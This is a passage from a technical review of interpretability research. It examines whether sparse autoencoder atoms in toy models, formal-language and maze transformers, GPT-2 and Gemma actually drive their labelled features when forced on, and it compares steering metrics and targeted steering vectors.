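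In competitive inertness, the atom points in the right direction, but other atoms always have higher pre-activations, so TopK sets it to zero. Bal sees this as the main cause of the 17 silent atoms in the first run. It is likely to occur in the degraded SAE, because eight suitable atoms are enough to reconstruct any activation in 8 dimensions. An SAE allowed to use 13 can therefore build the same activation in many ways, and training does little to make any one atom represent a feature.

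The evidence for competitive inertness is thin, however. Many of those 17 atoms could have been silent because they were poor matches or pointed against their features. In the rerun, all five silent atoms on the main test machine were structural. The only competitive case was a feature with a cosine of 0.924 in the degraded SAE. It appeared when Bal ran the same code on Windows, where the count rose from 3 silent atoms among 18 matches to 4 among 19. The two versions of the software round numbers differently in the last digit, and that difference determined both whether the pair counted as a match and whether the atom ranked in the top 13. Near the cut-off, then, a rounding difference can make an atom silent in one run and active in the next, whereas an opposed atom stays silent in every run.

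### A test of the atom or of its direction

Forcing the silent atom 78 to −1 adds −1 times its decoder direction to the activation. This vector has a cosine of 0.9997 with feature 8's true direction, so adding the true direction itself would give almost the same result. The experiment therefore shows that adding this direction produces feature 8, but not that atom 78, as the SAE uses it, is related to feature 8, because the encoder never outputs −1.

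The sign of the forced value doesn't matter to someone who only wants to turn the feature on, but it does matter if the result is meant to support the atom's label. "Atom 78 stands for feature 1" is a claim about what the network contains when the code value is positive. Forcing a positive value tests that claim within the range the encoder uses, whereas a negative value is one the encoder never produces, unless the SAE has signed codes like those of AbsTopK.

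Even forcing an atom to a positive value tests little in this toy model, because almost nothing comes after the SAE. The output for each feature is the activation's component along that feature's direction, plus a constant, passed through a ReLU. If an atom's cosine with the feature is 0.99 and the sign is right, forcing it on must raise that component, so the feature's output will rise unless the push is too small to reach the ReLU's threshold. Bal defines write-inertness but, for this reason, has no example of it. The steering specificities also measure side effects, but these too follow from the overlaps between known directions.

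Bal varied the sign of the forced value but does not report results for a range of magnitudes, so the measured specificities apply to only one strength. A harder test of whether a matched atom drives its feature would require a network that does nontrivial computation after the SAE.

### Models that could support such a test

Several other testbeds have known features, but most studies that use them test only whether SAEs detect those features. The largest testbeds use synthetic activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only under a broader one, as "golden retriever" falls under "dog". The benchmark scores an SAE by how well its atoms' directions match the features and how accurately the atoms fire. None of the SAE designs tested recovered the features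 perfectly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations well without learning the true features.

A forcing test can't be run on the benchmark, because its activations don't belong to a network that produces an output. The benchmark also matches atoms by absolute cosine, as Bal does, but it is unlikely to contain antipodal pairs, since each feature's closest neighbour has an absolute cosine of only about 0.15 on average. The silent atoms in Bal's audit may therefore be typical of small models that pack their features into regular shapes, and much rarer where directions are closer to random.

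Researchers can also build a network whose workings they know. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses transformers compiled from short programs, such as one that sorts a list, and identifies from SAE codes which attention components each program needs. The method ranked the components perfectly on four programs, but it only reads the codes and doesn't force any on. Models that do a single task can also have too few features to show superposition, which leaves an SAE nothing to separate. *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of partly artificial transformers with known circuits, leaves out the study of features for this reason.

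*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network in which part of each layer's output is designed to be a sum of a few known vectors. SAE atoms trained on that output matched the vectors less well than a transcoder's atoms did. A transcoder is a related network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, and its atoms' average cosine similarity to the vectors was 52.6% higher. The comparison covers only directions, but this design would allow atoms to be forced on in a network that has both known features and later layers.

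Board games provide richer features whose true values are still known. OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello, encodes which squares hold which pieces, and anyone can check its output against the rules. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trains SAEs with non-negative codes on such models for Othello and chess. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes atoms that fire when a particular square is a legal move and contribute directly to the model's score for that move. This suggests that the atoms affect the score on inputs where they fire naturally, but it doesn't test the effect of forcing them on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, detect illegal moves from OthelloGPT's activations, somewhat better with some SAEs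 than without. They leave to future work whether pushing the activations towards an illegal move would make the model play it.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) tested ways of editing an Othello model's internal representation of the board without SAEs. Every method worked under the standard rules. In a variant where players place discs by adjacency, steering along directions from a linear probe failed and only one other method succeeded. In another variant, the model could predict the next move without representing a disc's colour separately from its square, and every edit failed. A person can therefore name a feature and check it on the board even if the network has no separate use for it. Forcing an atom matched to such a feature might have no effect because of the choice of feature.

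### Formal languages: atoms that fire but have no effect

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, forced atoms on in small transformers. They wrote three artificial languages with exact grammars: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and a small fragment of English with ten words for each part of speech. For each language they trained a transformer with two blocks, and more than 99% of the strings it generated were valid. They placed an SAE after the first block, so a forced value had to pass through the second block before it could affect the output.

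The matched atoms detected their features very well. One atom's code value had a correlation of 0.985 with the presence of an adjective. In the arithmetic model, another atom's code value had a correlation of 0.972 with positions where exactly one more expression was needed to complete the string.

Menon and colleagues first found the largest value that each atom reached in 1,280 strings. They then clamped the adjective atom at every token while the English model generated text, using eleven evenly spaced values from minus the atom's maximum to plus that maximum. They included negative values in case the atom's effect ran opposite to its label. The proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech stayed essentially the same at every value, and so did the share of grammatical sentences. In this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, so an effective adjective atom should have produced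 more nouns.

Steering with the arithmetic atom worked no better. Menon and colleagues gave the model four unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and clamped the atom to its maximum, zero and minus its maximum. The model added exactly the required number every time.

These atoms are the reverse of atom 78 in Bal's audit. They fire when the feature is present, but forcing them doesn't change the output, so they are write-inert within the tested range. This null result is stronger than most because the experiment covered both signs and many sizes. Ablating the atoms by setting them to zero had no visible effect either. However, the experiment didn't test values above the natural maximum or rule out that several atoms carry the same information. In the English model, for example, atoms for individual words could also carry the information that a word is an adjective,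 and these would remain in place when the general adjective atom was forced or removed.

Menon and colleagues then changed the SAE's training and left the language model alone. They added a term to the loss that rewards atoms with a predictable effect. Let g(z) be the scores for the next token that result from a code z. For two tokens in the same string with codes z₁ and z₂, and a random λ between 0 and 1, the new term is the mean squared difference between

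g(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂)  and  λg(z₁) + (1 − λ)g(z₂)

A code halfway between two tokens' codes should therefore produce scores halfway between those tokens' scores. Each token is paired with the token in the string whose code is most similar to its own, to keep the changes small.

The new SAEs also had atoms for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and steering with these worked. Forcing adjective atoms on produced more nouns, and forcing verb atoms on produced fewer verbs, as the grammar predicts. The language model had not changed, so it must have been able to respond to these features all along. The earlier null result applied only to the particular atoms tested and did not show that the model lacked a usable direction for adjectives.

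The training rewarded SAEs for changing the model's output in an orderly way, so their success in the forcing test partly reflects that training. It could have found directions that the second block responds to but that the model seldom uses on its own. The share of grammatical sentences also dropped steeply as soon as the parts of speech shifted. Menon and colleagues relate this to the difficulty of separating correlated features. The procedure may also contribute, because forcing the adjective atom on at every token pushes the model towards a noun even after another noun, which the grammar never allows.

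The method also works better for features with a simple route to the output. After an adjective, verb or adverb, the possible next words depend only on that part of speech. After a noun, they depend on whether it is the subject or the object, which the model has to compute with attention. There were no working noun atoms, and the new SAEs for the bracket and arithmetic models had no interpretable atoms. When Menon and colleagues clamped an adjective atom and traced the change through the second block, almost all of the effect on the output came through the MLP rather than attention.

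### Mazes: atoms that add a path

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest success with ordinary SAEs. Its transformers read a maze as a list of connections between neighbouring cells, with a semicolon after each, followed by a start and a goal. They then write the path one cell at a time. The mazes have no loops, so each has one solution. If forcing an atom on adds a connection, the model should take the shortest path with that connection in place.

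Spies and colleagues studied two six-layer models, Terry and Stan, which solve 94.3% and 96.6% of mazes. The models differ mainly in how they encode position, with Terry using rotary encoding and Stan learning a separate vector for every position in the input. Spies and colleagues trained an SAE after the first block of each model and matched atoms by firing pattern. They fitted decision trees to predict, from the SAE codes at a semicolon, whether a given connection had just appeared. For Terry, one atom was nearly enough to predict each connection. For Stan, the prediction required two atoms, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections.

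To add a connection, they set its atom to its highest observed value at every semicolon, since a connection that is missing from the maze has no semicolon of its own. They tried 200 mazes for each connection and counted a success only if the model had solved the original maze and then behaved as if the connection existed. In one example, turning on atom 250 made Terry walk between two cells that the maze did not connect.

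A random disturbance might make the model fail, but it would rarely make the model follow a different correct path through one particular new opening. This test therefore largely serves as its own control, and success is good evidence that the later layers use the atom's direction to represent the feature its firing pattern suggests.

Adding connections worked better than removing them by setting the atoms to zero. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Terry might also get the same information from the names of the two cells, which remain in the input, where later layers can still attend to them. Every removal failed in Stan, but the mazes in that test had more connections than Stan could handle even without an intervention, so the comparison is not evidence about Stan's atoms.

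Forcing an atom on to add a connection worked in 35% of cases in Stan. That is low for a reliable atom, but Stan fails when the extra connections are given as text, because its learned position vectors do not extend to longer inputs. A forced atom adds a connection without lengthening the input, so the later layers could use information that the model could not have processed as text.

Spies and colleagues also repeated the additions with every atom forced to a value of 10, which was mostly less effective than using each atom's own maximum. This may be because the maxima differ between atoms. For one connection, the atom in Terry never exceeded 4.7 in their examples, while the specific atom in Stan reached 12.0. A value of 10 was therefore about twice the natural maximum in Terry and slightly below it in Stan.

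## Tests on next-token predictions in language models

Ordinary language models have no list of true features and no output reserved for each one, so an experimenter has to define the target feature using text. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. To test an atom for beekeeping, an experimenter might first choose the atom using some prompts about beekeeping and some about other things. They would then force the atom on and measure how far the logits of chosen words such as "hive" and "honey" rise.

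### A census of a GPT-2 dictionary

Bal repeated the toy-model audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. This SAE reads the residual stream just before the ninth of the model's twelve blocks, so a forced value passes through four blocks before it affects the logits. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) audited the same dictionary in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* and give its size as 24,576 atoms.

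Bal wrote 83 concepts by hand, from geography to glassblowing, with eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. Bal computed each concept's probe direction from the difference between its positive and negative prompts at the last token, and counted a cosine of 0.5 or more as a match. For each concept, Bal measured its own set of words and used the other concepts' words as off-target features.

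Only seven of the 83 concepts had an atom above the matching threshold, and one of those seven atoms never fired on its concept's prompts. Bal reports this as 14%, but one case in seven is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 58%. The median steering specificity was 2.23 (95% interval 0.69 to 3.54), so the typical matched atom raised its own concept's words about twice as much as it moved other concepts' words, compared with 38 times in the rerun of the toy model. The median for ablation was 1.63 (0.05 to 5.34). Both intervals include 1, the value for an untargeted effect.

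### Why the specificity was low

The probe direction is the weakest part of the setup, as Bal acknowledges. A difference between two sets of eight prompts reflects everything that separates them, including sentence form and the choice of last word. A cosine of 0.5 between the probe direction and the atom is well above chance, since the best of 24,576 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would reach only about 0.15. But three quarters of the probe direction's squared length is still orthogonal to the atom. The probe direction also determines which atom the experimenter forces and with which sign. Bal points out that the steering measurement doesn't depend on the probe direction, which is true once that choice has been made.

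Bal also passes the SAE's reconstruction to the later blocks without adding back the reconstruction error. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the post that released a set of such SAEs, reports a prediction loss of 3.3 to 3.6 with reconstructed activations, against 3.3 normally. At worst, this lowers the probability of the correct next token by about a quarter on average. The error affects the steered and unsteered runs equally, so it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 2 and 38.

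Steering may fail because of the dictionary itself. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested whether editing atoms from four open SAEs for GPT-2 small could change the country that the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, or the reverse. The SAEs struggled to match the model's individual neurons, and none came close to directions learned specifically for the task. An optimiser chose which atoms to edit, so a poor choice of a single atom could not have caused these results.

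Part of the gap probably comes from the ratio. In the toy model, a ReLU holds many absent features at exactly zero, which keeps the off-target change small. Logits have no such floor, so almost any push changes almost all of them. Some of this change may not affect the probabilities. Suppose that forcing an atom raises the target's logit by 3 and moves the others by 0.5, half of them up and half down, for a specificity of 6. If the push also adds 2 to every logit, the probabilities stay the same, but the target now rises by 5, the others change by 2 on average, and the specificity falls to 2.5. Subtracting the mean logit before computing the ratio avoids this. A specificity of 2 in logits and one of 38 in the toy model's outputs are therefore not directly comparable.

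### One atom for many concepts

Atom 14149 was the best match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. These matches had cosines from 0.30 to 0.70, so at least one of the seven accepted matches involved this atom. Two other atoms were each the best match for five concepts, and another was the best match for four. Bal found that the same few atoms recurred across three sets of 33, 48 and 83 concepts.

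Bal suggests that the dictionary has too few separate directions, so that distant concepts match the same atom, but leaves open whether the probe directions are the cause. Some evidence suggests that they are. The eight matches with atom 14149 include both signs, so if the atom represented these concepts, some of them would be opposites of others. A property of the prompts unrelated to their subjects, such as formality, would produce this pattern if it were higher in the positive set for some concepts and in the negative set for others. When Bal added concepts for individual countries, with prompts all written from one template, the collisions became more frequent. The final set avoids templates, but this result shows that the form of the prompts can affect the match. Removing any component that the 83 probe directions share and then repeating the matching would help settle the question.

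Until then, "the matched atom" may mean only the atom with the highest cosine, and some atom always has the highest cosine. Forcing atom 14149 to a given value changes the logits in the same way whether the experimenter is testing it for law or for astronomy. The logits of legal words might well rise, but this would be weak evidence for the label unless they rose more than the logits of words for the other concepts that share the atom.

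Many atoms in this dictionary can also correlate with a single property. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences in which it had to predict which of two people received something, and found 146 atoms whose activations differed significantly between right and wrong answers. With so many candidates, the top-ranked atom may not be the one that affects the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing atoms by statistical scores alone gives suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks, and that atoms close to the probe direction tend to steer about equally well. This supports using closeness to the probe direction to find a group of candidates, which the experimenter then has to test.

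### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, avoid prompts and probe directions by deriving the target words from the atom itself. A model's last step multiplies the final activation by an unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits. The logit lens applies this step early, skipping the layers in between. Applied to an atom's decoder direction d_j, it gives a logit for every token:

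W_U · LN(d_j)

LN is the model's final normalisation. The 20 tokens with the highest values form the atom's list, L. For the "primary" atom described earlier, the top tokens in L are variants of "primary".

The input score compares this list with the text that activates the atom. Take up to 100 sentences in which the atom fires strongly, and collect the token in each on which it fires most. The input score is the share of these tokens that are on the list:

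S_in = (collected tokens that are in L) / (all collected tokens)

The output score measures whether forcing the atom on makes the model predict a token from the list. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and the experimenter adds to the atom's code value 10 times the largest code value of any atom on that input. Let p be the probability of the best-ranked token from the list, r its rank in the vocabulary, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Then:

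P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Here is an example with invented numbers and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Without steering, the best-ranked token on each atom's list has rank 4,000 and probability 0.00001, so P is about 0.00001.

| Effect of forcing the atom on | Rank r | Probability p | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listed token dominates | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| All 20 listed tokens become equally likely | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
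| Listed tokens rise but remain unlikely | 300 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Even rank 1,000 reduces P by only 0.4%, so in practice the output score is the probability of a single token. The second atom in the table puts 80% of the probability on its list, nearly as much as the first, but its score is 20 times lower. A low score can therefore mean either that the atom promotes many different words or that it promotes none.

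Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random atoms in each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 atoms in all. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few atoms scored highly on both, though the paper gives no percentage. The "primary" atom, in layer 8, has an output score of 0.000005. An atom for "hair" in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0.

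They conclude that some atoms detect patterns in the input while others shape the output. The scores support this only in part. An atom that fires on "San" and makes "Francisco" more likely would have an input score of zero, despite being a perfect detector of "San", because its list contains "Francisco" instead. Since English seldom repeats a word immediately, an atom that promotes particular next tokens will rarely fire on a token from its own list. An early atom can also influence the output through later computation that the logit lens skips, and a list taken directly from its decoder direction would miss this.

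The few atoms with high input and output scores show a similar pattern. One has "contact" at the top of its list and fires on that word, but forcing it on makes the model write "lenses", which is further down the list. Another has "enter" at the top and produces "into". Arad and colleagues found that atoms with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur alongside the top token on their list. They suggest that these atoms may be less useful for steering, even when their output scores are also high.

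### What filtering by output score gains

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts steering in longer text. They had the models continue 50 neutral openings for up to 20 tokens and counted the tokens from the atom's list in each continuation. For each atom, they used the strength that best balanced this count against perplexity.

Without a filter, the texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens each. Keeping only atoms with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the atoms and raised the average by around 0.4. Random selections of the same size did not significantly improve it. Atoms in late layers averaged about 0.8 before filtering, so choosing late layers accounts for part of the gain. Filtering those atoms raised their average to the same 1.1 to 1.4.

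A single prediction after one neutral prompt therefore helps predict 20 tokens of text after 50 other prompts. However, the same list of tokens defines both the filter and the measure of success, so the experiment shows only that some atoms reliably produce the words their direction points to, whether or not those words fit the atom's label. *AxBench* provides stronger evidence, because its targets are labelled concepts and filtering also improved the scores.

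### Describing atoms by their effects

If an atom's effect differs from what activates it, an experimenter can measure the effect first and then write a label for it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, did this with a method called intervention scoring. A language model sees which next tokens become more likely after a push on the atom and writes a short description, z. A second model, the scorer, then reads text generated with and without the push and estimates how likely the description is in each case:

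S = average of log p(z | steered text) − average of log p(z | ordinary text)

If the description "numbers" has a log-probability of −4 after steered texts and −6 after ordinary ones, the score is 2, so the steered texts make the description about 7.4 times as likely. Strong enough steering would make almost any atom easy to describe, because the model would produce the same few tokens every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the steering strength for each atom until the next-token probabilities had changed by a set amount in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

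Atoms from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a random one, and higher than the same atoms with their descriptions shuffled. Intervention scores correlated slightly negatively with scores for how well a description predicts an atom's firing. One atom in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words related to reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. Each prompt ended at a token on which the atom was already firing, so this was not a strict forcing test. The test also used only eight generated tokens, too few to show much about text quality.

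*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels directly by forcing atoms on. A judge model saw a description and three sets of text, one generated with the described atom forced on and two with random atoms forced on, and picked the set that matched the description. For residual-stream SAEs in Gemma 2, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating texts, 57% with those based on the logit lens, and 55% with those based on measured logit changes. Chance was 33%. Labels drawn from inputs therefore give some indication of an atom's effect, and the alternatives did only modestly better in this test. Combining input and output information worked best.

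Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used an AI agent to write separate descriptions of an atom's inputs and effects, revising each one after testing it. Their output score differs from that of Arad and colleagues. It takes the logit increases that the description covers, subtracts the decreases for tokens that it wrongly covers, and divides by the total increase. If the increases total 10, and the description covers increases of 7 and decreases of 1, the score is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6.

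For 215 atoms in Gemma 2 2B, both descriptions passed their tests, and in 70.7% of these cases the two had different meanings. Most of the differences were understandable. An atom that fires on tourism promotes destinations such as Malibu, and one that fires on currencies promotes the names of countries. A few had no apparent connection, as with an atom that fires on "progress" and promotes British words such as "whilst". A language model and the researchers judged whether the meanings were the same, and a looser standard would lower the percentage. But any readout that uses words chosen in advance can miss a related effect. An experimenter who tested the tourism atom with "tourist" and "travel" might find little or no rise and wrongly call the atom write-inert, unless they also looked at the tokens that rose most.

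### Intervention success and coherence

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues proposed counting successes in the generated text. They chose ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts that could lead to any of them. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that contain the topic's word or phrase within 30 generated tokens. They also had a language model rate each output for coherence, meaning grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and plotted coherence against success. The plot shows whether an intervention works at a strength that leaves the text coherent.

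Each edit's size was measured as a fraction of the activation's length so that the methods could be compared. SAE atoms needed larger edits than the logit lens to reach a reasonable success rate, partly because the SAE's reconstruction error was not added back. Logit-lens edits and a trained variant of them succeeded in about 50–60% of outputs while keeping coherence close to normal, and SAEs did much worse. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of the interventions.

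Bhalla and colleagues mainly blame the labels for the poor SAE results from 2024. They chose atoms by searching a public database of labels, and an atom labelled as references to coffee sometimes promoted "beans". The test also favoured the logit lens, which directly raises the logit of the word whose appearance counts as success. Later results on output scores support the explanation about labels, because filtering changed only the choice of atoms and roughly doubled the number of target tokens. The 2024 results are therefore better evidence about atoms chosen by label than about the best atoms in those dictionaries.

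### From one prediction to a generated text

Testing a single next-token prediction has advantages over generating text. It involves no random sampling, measures the change in probability of every token in the vocabulary, including those that become less likely, and can detect effects too small to show up in a few dozen samples.

A next-token test can detect effects too small to matter in practice. A logit increase of 3 multiplies a token's odds by about 20. A token that started at one in a million rises to one in 50,000, which gives it about a 0.2% chance of appearing in 100 tokens of text. But small increases can matter over many tokens. If steering raises a word's probability from 0.1% to 2% at every step, its chance of appearing within 30 tokens rises from 3% to 45%, assuming the steps are independent.

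When a model generates text, each token becomes part of the input for the next. At high strength, the "hair" atom made the model repeat "hair" until the text ended. A one-step test can't detect this, since the first "hair" looks like a success. Repetition is likely at the strength used for the output score, which adds 10 times the largest code value. In the examples of Arad and colleagues, the best strengths for three atoms that steered well were between 1.6 and 6 times that value.

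A null result also applies only to the chosen words at one position. After "In my experience," for example, the next word is often "the" or "I", whatever the sentence is about. Some features, such as sarcasm or a preference for short sentences, may not noticeably raise the probability of any particular next word. To test an atom for one of these features, the experimenter has to let the model write and then assess the whole text.

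## Reading the effect back through the dictionary

An SAE can help assess whole texts. Its atoms respond to thousands of different properties, so an experimenter can measure which of them change without first choosing a list of words. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy introduced this method in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024). They used it to measure how forcing an atom on changes a model's writing, and then to build vectors that steer better than the atoms' own directions.

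### Measuring the change in generated text

The measurement has four steps:

1. Add a multiple of a vector to the residual stream at some layer and let the model write many short texts.
2. Let the model write another set of texts without steering.
3. Feed both sets to the unsteered model and encode the activation at the same layer for every token.
4. Average the code values over all tokens and texts in each set, and subtract.

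With f(x) for the code of an activation x, the result is

y = E_steered[f(x)] − E_unsteered[f(x)]

The vector y has one entry per atom. When the added vector is an atom's decoder direction, that atom's entry in y is the target rise and the other entries are off-target changes.

In the third step, the unsteered model processes the finished text, so an atom's activation rises only if the steered model generated text that activates it. This step is needed because encoding the steered activations directly would make the atom's activation appear to rise just because the experimenter had added its direction.

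Chalnev and colleagues measured y for every atom in a 16,384-atom SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 896 texts of 32 tokens for each atom. An entry of 1 could mean that an atom fired with an activation of 32 on one extra token per text, or with an activation of 2 on half of all tokens. The largest entries therefore tend to belong to atoms that fire often or have large activations. Dividing each entry by the atom's usual variation would make the entries easier to compare.

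Equal pushes along different directions can have very different effects on a model. Chalnev and colleagues therefore adjust the strength for each vector until the model's cross-entropy loss is 0.5 higher than normal. This loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, and a rise of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. If y then shows no rise in the target, the push was at least strong enough to disturb the model's predictions. But the rule doesn't distinguish intended changes from unwanted ones. If the experimenter wants the model to write French, an atom that achieves this would raise the loss on English text, and the rule would then limit its strength. The rule also doesn't help with choosing the sign.

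### An atom for months that produces years

Atom 12904 in this SAE fires on the names of months, but adding its direction makes the model write the digits of years. These are the five largest entries in its y:

| Atom that rose | Rise in mean code value |
|---|---|
| 6810: no clear pattern, fires on 45% of tokens | 4.58 |
| 8641: the number two | 1.38 |
| 8223: the space before a number | 1.31 |
| 8233: the last digit of a year | 0.98 |
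| 10356: the third digit of a year in the 2000s | 0.98 |

Atom 12904 itself is not among the ten largest. Chalnev and colleagues found that it fires only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. The label "months" was accurate but omitted this context, which explains the effect.

An atom fires in response to the text so far, but forcing it on changes the text that follows. A test that counted words from the label, in this case the names of months, would probably have missed the effect, as it would for the tourism atom that promotes the names of destinations. Chalnev and colleagues say they picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such atoms are. They also describe an atom that fires on "say" and, when forced on, raises an atom for "hello". For other atoms, the label does predict the effect. Forcing on a wedding atom raised its own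 mean code value by 2.35 and that of an atom for wedding invitations and venues by 2.42.

Steering with the month atom raised atom 6810 the most, and this change is the hardest to interpret. Atom 6810 also rose the most when Chalnev and colleagues steered with the "say" atom, so part of its response may be common to many kinds of steering, though it rose much more with the month atom. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe atom 6810 as firing mostly on copyright licences, which often contain years. If that is right, its rise may be another sign that the model was writing years. The dictionary can detect a change that nobody predicted, but explaining it requires a good label for the atom that rose.

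### Predicting effects and building a targeted vector

Chalnev and colleagues next trained a linear function, the effect approximator, to predict y from the steering vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

Column M_j of the matrix M contains the weights for predicting the change in atom j, and b contains a constant for each atom. The approximator was trained on 50,000 decoder directions and their measured effects. These directions came from a larger SAE on the same layer, with about 65,000 atoms.

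Adding a vector x of length 1 is predicted to change atom j by x·M_j + b_j, which is largest when x points along M_j. The SAE's training doesn't force the decoder direction d_j to point the same way. In a made-up example, let d_j = (1, 0) and M_j = (0.3, 0.4). Ignoring b_j, adding d_j raises the atom by 0.3. Adding (0.6, 0.8), which is also of length 1 but points along M_j, raises it by 0.5.

The month atom suggests why the two directions differ. Training fits d_j to help reconstruct activations at tokens where the atom fires, and this atom fires after the model has read a month. Making the model write a month would probably require pushing it towards its state just before a month, such as after "1st of". A direction that represents what the model has just read need not make the model write the same thing next.

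The rule for choosing strength also affects M. A direction that disturbs many things reaches the loss limit at a low strength, so its measured effects are small. The approximator receives every vector scaled to length 1, so it learns to predict small effects for this direction. As Chalnev and colleagues point out, M_j therefore favours directions that raise atom j without disrupting much else, even though its formula ignores the other atoms.

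The full targeted vector has a second term:

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

They then rescale s to length 1. The constants in b approximate the changes that steering causes regardless of direction. Mb is the direction that would produce more of those changes, so subtracting it counteracts them. The largest constants belong to atoms that fire very often, including one for repeated patterns and one that fires at almost every position.

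An alternative is to use the pseudoinverse of M to solve for a vector that raises atom j and leaves every other atom unchanged. This did much worse, perhaps because an exact solution relies on small, poorly estimated differences between the columns of M.

### How much better the targeted vector steers

Chalnev and colleagues compared three vectors on each of nine targets, such as weddings, anger and writing in French. The vectors were the decoder direction of a matching atom, the difference of means between texts with and without the feature, and the targeted vector. With each vector, they generated 256 continuations of "I think" at a range of strengths. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated how well the texts met the target and how coherent they were, and the score is the product of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the highest score at any strength for four of the targets, and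 the mean for all nine.

| Target | Atom's own direction | Difference of means | Targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.538 |
| Wedding | 0.263 | 0.177 | 0.543 |
| Praise | 0.265 | 0.133 | 0.284 |
| Christian | 0.090 | 0.349 | 0.330 |
| Mean of nine | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 |

The London atom's own direction never made the model mention London, even at high strengths. Someone who tested only this direction could have concluded that Gemma-2-2B has no direction for writing about London, but the targeted vector is one. London accounts for part of the gap between the means, but without it the means would still be 0.144, 0.238 and 0.338. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, the means were 0.218, 0.253 and 0.338, and the difference-of-means vector beat the targeted vector on four of the nine targets.

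Some of the gain may come from the second term of the vector. Coherence normally falls as steering gets stronger, but with the targeted vectors it first rose, from 0.64 to about 0.71. Pushing against Mb alone had a similar effect but also filled the texts with proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may simply have scored such texts higher. But a rise in coherence of this size could not by itself explain a mean score almost three times that of the atoms' own directions.

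They also applied a single rotation to the decoder directions of all atoms, again subtracting the Mb term. The resulting vectors had a mean score of 0.312, most of the way from the plain atoms' score to that of the targeted vectors. If the rotation caused the improvement, most of the difference between the directions that reconstruct features and those that produce them is systematic, rather than the result of a few badly learned atoms.

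These results make a failed forcing test with the atom's own direction less informative about the model. Success with the targeted vector shows that some direction makes the model write text on which the atom fires, but it isn't evidence that the atom drives the feature, because the vector is not the atom's direction.

The approximator can also be used to target several atoms at once. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) does this by replacing M_j with a weighted sum of columns. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes that method as combining a general mapping from vectors to effects with the use of example texts to decide which atoms matter for a task.

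### Effects on atoms in later layers

Text generated under steering reflects both the atom's immediate effect and the influence of the words already written. Once the model has written "2015", later tokens may concern that year even if the atom would not have affected them directly. To measure the immediate effect alone, an experimenter can push on the atom and encode a later layer's activation in the same forward pass, before the model writes anything.

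*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured 300 atoms in this way in each of four models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, Duan added one unit of an atom's direction at layer 12 and recorded the changes in an SAE at layer 16. The side-effect measure is the number of frequently active later atoms that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits. Duan added the direction instead of clamping the atom so that the push had the same sign in every context.

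Duan then tried to predict these side effects from measurements that require no steering, such as how close an atom's direction is to those of other atoms and which atoms fire with it. These predictions were better than those based only on how often or how strongly an atom fires. The advantage was clear in Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small but weak in Gemma-2-2B. The most useful measurements differed between models. Choosing atoms predicted to have fewer side effects reduced side effects on new texts in GPT-2 small and Llama and partly in Gemma, but the reduction in Pythia was not statistically reliable.

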